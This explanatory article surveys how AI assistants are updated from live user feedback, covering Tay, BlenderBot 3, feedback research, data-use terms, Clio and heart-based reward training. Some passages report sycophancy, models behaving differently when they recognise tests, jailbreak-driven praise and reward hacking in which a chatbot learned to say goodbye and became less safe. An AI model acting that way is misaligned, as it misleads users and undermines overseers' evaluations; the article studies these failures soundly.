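# How AI assistants learn safety and the handling of uncertainty from live user interactions

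## How a deployed assistant learns from its users

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text in reply to what a person types. The companies that run these assistants keep records of many conversations, including whether people clicked a thumbs-up, rephrased their question, kept a suggested edit or gave up. A company uses these records, called live interaction data, to work out where the assistant went wrong. It then changes the assistant, releases the new version and starts collecting data again.

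### Training, and what it misses

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine which text it produces. Developers set them in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This teaches it language and a good deal of knowledge, but not specifically to be useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage and the next, reinforcement learning, for ChatGPT. Humans or existing models write the examples for fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

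OpenAI combines many reward signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe. Others measure whether it fits the company's written rules for model behaviour or whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals shapes the resulting model. Nobody can score millions of responses by hand, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score, such as the chance that a user would click thumbs-up.

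When training ends, the model's weights stop changing. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls the usual product a "static artifact" that gains nothing from the tasks it performs after release. Some of those tasks will be ones nobody prepared it for, because the developers had to guess what people would ask. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *BlenderBot 3* that paid workers who write training conversations follow the researchers' instructions, so their conversations are unlikely to match the public's changing wishes. Simulation doesn't solve this problem either. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues found it much easier to simulate the computer that Cursor's coding model works on than the person giving it instructions. People's habits also change. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for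 deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier.

Tests before release have the same weakness. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give three reasons: test prompts cover too little of what people do, testers often pick prompts because they are likely to cause failures, and models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. To address this, they cut real conversations off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow this use, with identifying details removed.

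### From Tay to frequent updates

The standard warning about learning from the public is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, but Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours because it was posting racist and sexist abuse. Some of that abuse involved no learning, although people usually retell the episode as the story of a machine that learned bigotry from trolls. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported that anyone could tweet "repeat after me" at Tay and have it post the message that followed. These press accounts don't make clear how much of the rest Tay had learned.

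Meta designed BlenderBot 3 (August 2022) to learn from the public. Adults in the United States could chat with it on a website, rate its messages and pick a reason for a thumbs-down. The model did not change during conversations. Shuster and colleagues planned to retrain it in large batches, which left time to filter out malicious users first. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reported that the project had collected over 353,000 conversations and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback, and that around 30% of participants were adversarial or abusive. In Meta's own evaluation, 94.4% of the retrained model's responses were good, against 85.3% for the original. Paid annotators had also judged a sample of the messages, so the improvement can't be credited to user feedback alone. Companies now update commercial assistants much more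 often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, in about a year, and in April 2025 it withdrew an update within days because it flattered users. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours.

### The loop, followed through one conversation

Suppose a user has two documents open, a sales report and an audit report, and types, "Summarise the report for me." The assistant summarises the sales report. The user answers, "No, the audit report. And use bullet points." The assistant tries again, and the user copies the second summary and leaves.

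The company first collects this data, if it is allowed to. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* explains that for ChatGPT this depends on a setting named "Improve the model for everyone". By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its Team, Enterprise and Education customers. So if our user works under an employer's contract, the exchange is probably never used for training, and neither is a lot of other office work.

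The company then has to interpret the exchange. The user gave no explicit feedback, meaning a deliberate rating, so the company has to infer the user's judgement from the correction and the copying, which are implicit feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an exact way to do part of this. The method splits the user's message into separate points. $V(x)$ is the set of all responses that fully satisfy the original request $x$, and $V(x;c)$ is the set of those that also satisfy a point $c$ from the user's reply. If the two sets are the same, every good response had to satisfy $c$, and the point is a "Fix" that belongs in the model's default behaviour. If $V(x;c)$ is smaller but not empty, $c$ is a "Spec", a preference that holds only under some conditions. Anything vague, contradictory or unrelated to the original request is "Null", and the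 model should learn nothing from it.

The bullet points are clearly a Spec, but "the audit report" is harder to classify. If the user had been discussing the audit for ten minutes, any valid summary had to be of the audit, so the correction is a Fix. If nothing earlier pointed to either document, summarizing the sales report was reasonable, and the correction only shows what this user wanted this time. A model that learned that "the report" means the audit report would fail the next user who means the sales report. The useful general lesson is probably to ask which report the user means. In Li and colleagues' system, the language model sorts the points itself using a fixed rubric, so a misreading here goes straight into the training data.

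*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the later stages in a live service. It describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper is a good guide to how the process works, but because Meta optimised the characters for engagement (roughly, how many people chat and how much), it is a poor guide to what an assistant should aim for.

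No company can train on everything it collects, so it has to choose which conversations to use. Meta's team removes conversations that fail privacy and safety filters, prunes near-duplicates, and then adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of the sample is first turns and no single character supplies more than 3% of conversations. Our exchange about the report might be dropped at this stage because it resembles many others.

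If it is kept, the developers turn it into training material. They could use the second summary as an example to imitate, or form a preference pair, which is two responses to the same request with one marked as better. Ranking the audit summary above the sales summary for the request "Summarise the report" would teach the model to guess, so an annotator could instead write "Which report do you mean?" and mark that as the better response. Meta's annotators do similar work, ranking alternative responses and rewriting poor ones. The team then runs supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on preference pairs, saving checkpoints along the way, which are versions of the model that it can test, release or restore.

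Testing starts with offline evaluation, which runs a checkpoint on a fixed set of prompts without live users. In our case, the set might hold a few hundred requests, some ambiguous and some clear, to test whether the new version asks for clarification too rarely or too often. A promising checkpoint then goes into an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others get the current one. Meta typically gives each group 10% of its traffic and compares them over a week. Of the eight versions it deployed after the public launch, seven beat the existing model on engagement.

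If a version passes, the company releases it to everyone and monitors ratings, complaints and usage in case it has to go back to the earlier checkpoint. Collection resumes, but the new conversations differ from the old ones because each version of the model partly determines the data for the next. If the assistant now asks which report the user means, the records will contain people's reactions to that question, some of them irritated, and fewer corrections of wrong guesses.

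### Where a lesson can be kept

An assistant can learn from a user faster within a conversation than through retraining. Once the user has typed "the audit report", those words are part of the text the model works from, and its next reply takes them into account within seconds. The model's weights don't change, so other users' assistants aren't affected. Li and colleagues note that the lesson is lost when the conversation ends unless something stores it.

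Saved memory lets an assistant learn from one user by keeping notes from earlier conversations, which the service can supply to the model in later ones. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, people can ask ChatGPT to remember a detail or let it draw on past chats, and they can turn off either function. Since April 2025, a background process has also picked out useful information without anyone asking. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* relays the company's own figures, in which adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, so even a stored preference for bullet points may not always take effect. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory that came from it, so removing a memory can take more than one step. Memory can also hold more than preferences.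 *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, that learns through a memory system while its weights stay fixed. The most limited feedback it gets is whether each task succeeded or failed.

A company can also change how an assistant behaves without retraining the model, by editing its system prompt or filters. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation, such as "if several documents fit the request, ask which one". Filters are separate programs that check messages. In BlenderBot 3, a safety classifier and a list of keywords screened both the user's message and the bot's reply, and the bot changed the subject if either looked unsafe. These changes can take effect for every user within hours. When OpenAI undid its April 2025 update, it altered the system prompt on the Sunday night, while the full return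 to the previous model took around 24 hours. Quick edits can also make behaviour harder to measure, as Williams and colleagues found when system-prompt updates complicated their comparison of misbehaviour rates within and between deployments.

Changing the weights is usually the slowest way for an assistant to learn, and it affects the most users. Meta released eight post-launch versions over about nine months, though Cursor's cycle takes only hours. Everyone who uses the new version gets the lesson, including people who never had the problem, and no user can delete it the way they delete a memory. Weight changes can also be limited to one user. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied small models meant to run on one person's device, which trained a small set of extra weights every night on that day's work. A lesson learned this way would reach only that person, although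 the users in these experiments were simulated. Lessons saved as memories can also end up in the weights, because OpenAI may use saved memories to improve its models when the training setting is on.

### Three things an assistant can be unsure of

In the invented conversation, the user's request could be read in two ways, and the assistant was unsure which was right. The user knew, so one clarifying question would have settled it.

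Suppose a user asks the assistant to get the audit report out of Dana's locked folder. The request is clear, but the assistant can't tell whether its purpose is harmful. The user may be covering for a colleague on leave, or snooping. Asking the user helps less here than it does with an ambiguous request, because a snoop can lie. The assistant has to weigh how likely harm is and how bad it would be, and perhaps offer a safer route, such as asking Dana for access.

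The remaining doubt is about the assistant's own facts. If the assistant writes in a summary that auditors found 14 irregularities, the user's request may be clear and harmless, but the number may still be wrong. The assistant should check the document or say that it isn't sure. Companies have not given these problems equal weight. In its 2025 account of launch checks, OpenAI wrote that the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while it used tests for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) more to track progress. It then committed to treating hallucination as grounds for blocking a launch too.

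User feedback is also much better evidence about some of these doubts than about others. A person who says "no, the audit report" is the authority on what they meant. Someone with a harmful purpose will be pleased when the assistant complies, so a thumbs-up from them may mean the assistant failed. And a user who hasn't read the audit cannot tell that the figure of 14 is wrong. Kongsilp observed this last problem in simulated customer service, where the customers could not see whether the agent had completed their task and often thanked it when it had failed.

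## Reading feedback from users' ratings, replies and actions

Thanks are only one of the signals a company can record, and most of the others are just as easy to misread. A rating, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, shows how one person felt about one answer, usually without a reason. A user may rephrase a question because the assistant misunderstood it or because they noticed how vague their own wording was. A correction is more useful because the user names what went wrong. A user who ignores the answer and asks about something else may be satisfied or may have given up. The user who copied the audit summary and left had what they needed, but someone who left in frustration could look much the same in the log. Returning the next day reflects how a person feels about the whole product or how strong their habit is, and is hard to trace to any particular answer.

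Companies could also record what people do while they read. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) collected 1,336 questions from 59 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They tracked the workers' mouse movements and used webcams to estimate where they were looking on each response. A reward model given only the text of the responses predicted people's preferences with 55% accuracy, and adding the mouse and gaze data raised that to 64%. That's a useful gain from data that takes users no effort to give, but more than a third of the predictions were still wrong, and few people would leave a webcam on for this purpose.

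### Five kinds of feedback in a reply

Much of the research concerns what users type next. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted these replies into one positive and four negative kinds. One of them read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models, and dropped those that were offensive or not in English. The remaining 223 contained 101 pieces of feedback. If the assistant has just summarised the wrong report, the five kinds might look like this:

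- **Repeat or rephrase** (37 cases): "Summarise the report from the auditors."
- **Make aware with correction** (18): "No, I wanted the audit report."
- **Make aware without correction** (13): "That's incorrect."
- **Ask for clarification** (24): "Are you sure that's the right report?"
- **Positive feedback** (9): "Thank you!"

In the fourth kind of feedback, the user asks for clarification, usually because the answer lacked something they expected. This is the mildest kind of negative feedback, since the answer was often on the right track.

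An earlier scheme had another category, for users who ignore an error and carry on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left it out because carrying on is informative only if we already know that the answer was wrong, and chat logs don't record that.

Only 9 of the 101 cases of feedback were positive, but this doesn't mean that most answers were bad. Users have more reason to correct the assistant than to thank it, because a correction may get them a better answer. About two thirds of the conversations contained no feedback.

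In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Of these, 75 came from LMSYS, where people mostly went to compare models, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. In the later turns, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, and little of it was positive. That rate probably overstates how common feedback is in ordinary use. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in the LMSYS conversations, and the WildChat sample was random but small. Long conversations may also contain more feedback because users keep going when something needs fixing.

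### Finding feedback automatically

Researchers have also used language models for this labelling. The model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used in 2024 flagged 134 passages in the hand-labelled conversations, of which 58 (43%) were real feedback. It found 58% of the feedback in those conversations. When the researchers removed the five categories and asked only for signs of satisfaction, the model flagged 693 passages and got none right, often because it mistook the user's original request for a reaction to the answer.

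Liu and colleagues improved on this by adding worked examples to the instructions for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model then labelled 49% of messages correctly, compared with 22% under the earlier instructions, choosing from six labels (the five kinds plus "no feedback"). It still found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. The paper also reports 42% accuracy at deciding whether a message contains feedback but 55% at the harder task of also deciding whether that feedback is positive or negative, and these two figures are hard to reconcile. Current models probably do better than either of these detectors, but a company that trains on automatically detected feedback still needs to check how much of it is real.

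### Does the content of a complaint help?

Developers can learn from a complaint that an answer failed, and often why. Liu and colleagues tested whether the reason is useful for training. They took requests whose first answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each, one given only the request and one also given the failed answer and the user's complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on one set of answers or the other, using 20,000 conversations each time.

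They tested the trained models on MTBench, a set of 80 fairly short questions that people wrote for testing, and on 500 questions from WildBench, a set of longer, more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers. Each cell below gives the score after training on answers written without the complaint, then the score after training on answers written with it.

| Source of complaints | Model | MTBench | WildBench |
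|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.65 → 24.47 |
| LMSYS | Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 48.97 → 41.47 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 27.97 → 23.38 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.66 → 31.80 |

Training on the complaints improved MTBench results in three cases out of four and worsened WildBench results every time. Vicuna's WildBench score even fell below the 26.0 it had before any of this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model trained on complaints learns to guess at unstated wishes, which can hurt its responses when the request leaves nothing unstated.

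Another likely cause is that many complaints apply only to the person who made them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Li and colleagues would call the vegan condition a Spec, so it shouldn't change the model's answer to the first request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort feedback from real chats, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to every user who asked the same thing. Liu and colleagues don't describe filtering out personal feedback, so much of their training data may have taught personal preferences as general rules.

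The 2026 paper is mainly a defence of user feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took good answers and had a model damage them in small ways. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. The same model and a much smaller one then revised the damaged answers, with or without feedback that explained the error. The large model repaired 95.6% with the feedback and 86.3% without it, and the small one repaired 77.9% with it and 42.7% without. Vaguer feedback also helped, but less. In a smaller test, the small model repaired 49% with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong (e.g. "That's incorrect"), 66% when told what the problem was and 81% when told how to fix it.

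Feedback from 1,000 real cases showed a similar pattern. The large model addressed the user's complaint 89% of the time when it was given the complaint and 70% when it wasn't. Yet a third model, used as a judge, more often chose the revision written without the complaint. When only the revision written with the complaint had solved the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time. It seemed to favour stylistic changes over substantive corrections. If automatic judges do this in general, studies that rely on them will underestimate the value of feedback.

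This only partly answers Liu and colleagues. Their reward model, which compared pairs of rewritten answers, may well have missed the same kind of repair. But their WildBench scores came from new requests unrelated to the complaints, so a judge missing a particular repair can't easily explain why those scores fell. The results from real chats also favour feedback by design, because they measure whether a revision did what the complaint asked, and a model that has read the complaint has an obvious advantage. Human checkers agreed only weakly with those automatic verdicts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though they agreed well on the deliberately damaged answers (0.81). The study gives good evidence that a complaint helps to repair the answer it refers to, but it didn't train a model, so it's less clear whether a complaint improves the next user's answer.

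### Praise can teach the wrong lesson

Training on praise can reward unsafe answers. In each of the two collections, Liu and colleagues compared the toxicity of 1,000 user requests that led to praise with that of 1,000 random requests. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. Some LMSYS users praised the model to encourage more harmful answers as they tried to jailbreak it, meaning to talk it out of its safety rules.

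The difference in toxicity was small, so most praise is probably sincere. But if developers reward every praised answer, they also reward answers to requests the model should have refused, and an average satisfaction score won't identify those answers. Complaints don't seem to be mostly about refusals. Fewer than 3% of answers in these collections were refusals, and the proportion was about the same whether users praised, complained or did neither.

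It's also unclear how much praise adds. In 2024 Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Mistral that had only been pre-trained, using about 8,400 examples in which users had reacted positively. GPT-4 rated the result better than the original model 78% of the time, compared with 75% when they used the same number of random chats instead. Most of the improvement evidently came from learning to hold a conversation.

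An older experiment used people's continued attention as the signal. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, worked with 3.1 million messages that Meta's BlenderBot had sent to the public. They trained classifiers to predict how a person would react to a message, for example whether they would reply or write at least 20 words. Without changing the chatbot's weights, they had it draft 20 possible messages and used a classifier to pick the one with the best predicted reaction.

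Without a classifier, 17% of the chatbot's messages were controversial. Choosing messages that were likely to get any reply raised this to 24.5%, possibly because provoking people makes them answer. Choosing for replies of at least five words raised it only to 19%. The 20-word target left it at 17% but increased unfriendly messages from 9% to 12.5%. When the researchers instead chose messages likely to get a joyful reply of at least five words, 8.5% were controversial, half the share without a classifier.

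When human judges compared the new messages with the original chatbot's, the 20-word target won by the largest margin, 12 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for joy combined with length. A team that looked only at these preferences would have chosen this version, even though it was more often unfriendly. GPT-3.5 labelled the controversial and unfriendly messages, and it agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time. The joy signal also has a drawback, since a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects that people want to discuss. BlenderBot was built for social chat, so these percentages won't carry over to an assistant that summarises reports, though developers of both face the temptation to count any reply as a success.

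### Whose feedback is missing

Most users never rate an answer, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. Suppose that a share $q$ of users are satisfied, that a satisfied user gives a rating with probability $a$, and that a dissatisfied one does so with probability $b$. If everyone rates honestly, the share of ratings that are positive is

$$\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}.$$

In a hypothetical example, 80% of users are satisfied, but only 1% of them rate the assistant, while 5% of dissatisfied users do. Only 44% of the ratings are then positive, which makes the assistant look much worse than it is. Collecting more ratings won't help, because the error comes from who gives them. Comparing two versions is more reliable, as long as satisfied and dissatisfied users each stay as likely to rate as before. If satisfaction rises to 90%, the share of positive ratings rises to 64%. But a change that only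 makes satisfied users more likely to rate would also raise that share.

Feedback in replies is also sparse. Of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, only about 334,000 were long enough for a user to have reacted to an answer in writing. The automatic method found feedback in about 115,000 of them, or roughly one in nine of the original million, and many of those detections were false. Both studies also used largely or entirely English data, so they provide little evidence about how people complain in other languages.

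Other users are missing because they have opted out of training or because their employer's contract excludes their chats from it. These people probably ask for different things than everyone else. For example, someone might turn training off before discussing a lawsuit or an illness, where mistakes can do serious harm.

Some users give feedback but can't judge the answer, like the simulated customers who thanked an agent that had failed. A user who can't read the damaged database command, for example, sees a fluent reply with a command that runs, and may well say thank you before discovering that every account is gone. Even people whose job is to check answers find this hard. The two annotators in the 2026 study set aside 16 of 110 answers to the technical questions as outside their knowledge, although one of them was a specialist in code and mathematics. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave up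 on having people compare full pairs of answers because the answers were too long and covered too many fields.

### What companies may use for training

Companies' terms partly determine which chats are used for training. OpenAI may train on chats from its Free, Plus and Pro plans unless users switch this off, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. Google trains its models on Gemini chats if the Keep Activity setting is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Human reviewers read some of these chats and suggest better responses.

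Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company trains on consumer chats if users allow it. Before autumn 2025, it did not train Claude on these chats by default. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allow training unless the user disables the setting. Both are accurate, but the default matters a great deal when many people never open their settings.

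Rating a response can override a user's choice about how their data is used. OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if they have opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a Gemini user has Keep Activity off and sends feedback, Google may use the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files, and keep what it reviews for up to three years. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, after separating it from the user's ID. People who are careful about privacy therefore have good reason not to rate responses, which makes the ratings even less representative.

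Opting out doesn't undo training that has already happened. OpenAI's opt-out covers new conversations only. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that the company also stops using stored chats in future training, but can't remove them from models it has already trained or begun to train. All three companies offer a temporary or incognito mode whose chats they don't use to train their assistants. Anthropic may still train its safety models on conversations that its safety filters flag, even if the user has opted out, and Google may have people review chats for safety whatever the user's settings.

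### Studying conversations in aggregate

A company can also learn from conversations without training on them or having staff read them one by one. This lets it learn from users who never rate replies or complain. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail a system Anthropic built to do this.

In Clio, a model first summarises each conversation in a short phrase, leaving out anything private. For our user with the two documents, this might be "summarise a business report". Clio then converts each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. A standard method called k-means sorts the phrases into groups, placing each one in the group whose average embedding is closest to its own. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and description, and Clio arranges the groups into broader categories. Analysts can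 explore the groups on a map, for example by colouring each one by how often Claude refused.

Clio protects privacy in several ways. The model must omit private details from both the conversation summaries and the group descriptions. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information. When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. They also created 19,476 artificial chats on known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

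Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation would show. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were generating spam for search engines, and to see where its safety filters flagged too much or too little. But Clio groups conversations by what people wanted, not by whether they got a correct answer, so it can't replace feedback or fact-checking. It also offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because such guarantees are hard to apply to its free-text output. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) challenges Clio's privacy protections by studying how an attacker might extract private information from its summaries.

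## Turning feedback into changes in the model

Developers must turn a user's dislike of an answer into a more exact training signal before they can use it to adjust a model's billions of weights. The signal might be a score for the answer, a better answer to compare it with, or a new probability for each of its words. Researchers and companies have described four ways to get such a signal from live feedback, and each fails in a different way.

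### A reward model trained on hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, can press and hold a response to put a heart on it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then used its scores to train the chatbot. They call the method RLUF.

They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts had the strongest positive link with whether new users came back. When a user's share of hearted responses on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But people who already like a product probably give more hearts and return more often, so a chatbot that earns more hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

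Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages. A reward model trained on a random sample could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting a heart, so Han and colleagues built a set of 1 million examples in which 10% had hearts. At the natural rate, it takes roughly 100 million messages to collect that many hearts. Each example held up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the user's latest message, the response and a label $s$, which was 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 if not. The reward model was a small version of Llama 3, Meta's openly released language model, altered to output a single number $p$ instead of text. Training made this quantity as small as possible:

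$$-\left[s\log p+(1-s)\log(1-p)\right]$$

The loss is small when $p$, the predicted probability of a heart, is close to 1 for responses with hearts and close to 0 for the rest. Because hearts were about 100 times as common in the training set as in real use, $p$ is better for ranking responses than for estimating how likely a heart is. The label 0 is also weak evidence that a response is bad, since it covers the many good ones whose readers didn't press anything.

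Another disadvantage of hearts, compared with preference pairs, is that each one belongs to a different conversation, so the reward model never trains on a better and a worse response to the same message. To measure the effect, Han and colleagues took a public set of preference pairs and kept only one response from each. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs.

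In tests, the heart predictor scored a response that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also applied it to ten earlier versions of the chatbot that Meta had compared in A/B tests. They averaged its scores for each version over the same 10,000 prompts, and these averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in the rate of hearts. Meta could therefore estimate before a release whether a new version would get more hearts. But none of the ten versions had been trained to score well on the predictor, and a predictor often becomes less reliable once a model is trained against it. The heart predictor was also poor at telling true answers from false ones.

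Han and colleagues then trained a larger Llama 3 model to earn hearts. For each prompt the model wrote four responses, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Two other reward models, trained on paid annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which gave three versions to compare. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

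| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Wrongful refusals | Responses with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 37%. The interval for the smaller rise runs from 0.7% to 19%, so the true effect could be close to nothing. Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, although one person may send dozens, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

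Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which is standard for reward models trained on preference pairs, annotators should prefer the higher-scoring of two responses with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference in points. The largest gap in the table is 0.25, which gives 56%. So annotators would probably prefer the original model's answers to those of the most heart-driven version, but not by a wide margin.

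The reward model also scored some valid refusals too low, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal, even a correct one. Filtering such cases out of the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. It didn't fully compensate, since safety violations on Meta's test prompts rose by 1.4 percentage points even at the lower weight.

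The strangest side effect was that the chatbot learned to end conversations. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. There also seems to be some reward hacking at the lower weight, although Han and colleagues report none that was visible. "Bye" became almost three times as common in that version's responses, and one sample response answers a greeting by saying how nice it was to chat. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?"

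One possible remedy, which Han and colleagues leave to future work, is to reward predicted hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness. A response that says goodbye to a user who has just arrived should fail that test. Even then, the model would mostly learn tone from hearts. The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the biggest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and companionship.

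### Rewriting the answer a user complained about

Users who complain about an answer often explain what was wrong with it, while a heart reaction doesn't show what was good. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used complaints to write better answers, then trained a model on the difference between the original and improved versions. They tested this method, called RLHI, on WildChat, the collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. Such feedback appears plentiful, since GPT-4o classed 26.5% of user messages as further attempts at the same request with some feedback, and only 1.25% as praise.

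In our example, the model would receive the user's complaint, the unwanted sales summary and the original request to summarise the report. It would then write a summary of the audit report. In the resulting preference pair, the new summary would be the preferred answer $y^+$ and the sales summary the rejected answer $y^-$.

Training on such a pair could teach the model to apply one user's meaning to everyone. To reduce this risk, Jin and colleagues add a persona, a short description of the user's preferences that a language model writes from the user's past conversations. If the persona mentions that the user works in auditing, the model can learn to choose the audit report for similar users instead of for everyone. This only works if the persona contains the relevant fact.

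The training method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which learns from pairs without a reward model. It compares the model being trained, $\pi$, with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_0$. For a conversation $x$ and persona $p$, training increases

$$\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x,p)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x,p)}\right]\right).$$

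The first fraction measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply training responds to it. The expression grows when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Many requests get no complaint, so Jin and colleagues also tried a persona-based variant. The model generates 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given the user's persona scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. If the persona includes a liking for statistics, answers with statistics should score higher.

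The researchers trained a small Llama model with each method and compared its answers with those ChatGPT had given to real users. OpenAI's o3 model read each user's earlier conversations and estimated which answer that user would prefer. The table also gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test in which a judge compares a model's answers to general requests with those of a reference model, with a correction for answer length.

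| Training | Wins on real users' requests | Wins on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers written without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Training on new answers written without the user's complaint produced about 70% of the gain on real users' requests. Including the complaint added 5.7 points on those requests, but only half a point on AlpacaEval. This suggests that complaints mainly help a model serve particular users and add little on general requests. That fits Liu, Zhang and Choi's mixed results, although here the complaint did no harm.

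Giving the trained models a persona when they answered raised results to 54.9% for the model trained on rewrites and 52.5% for the one trained with persona-based rewards. Ten participants, who judged 50 exchanges each, also preferred the trained models to the original, 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. But like o3, the participants had to guess what someone else wanted.

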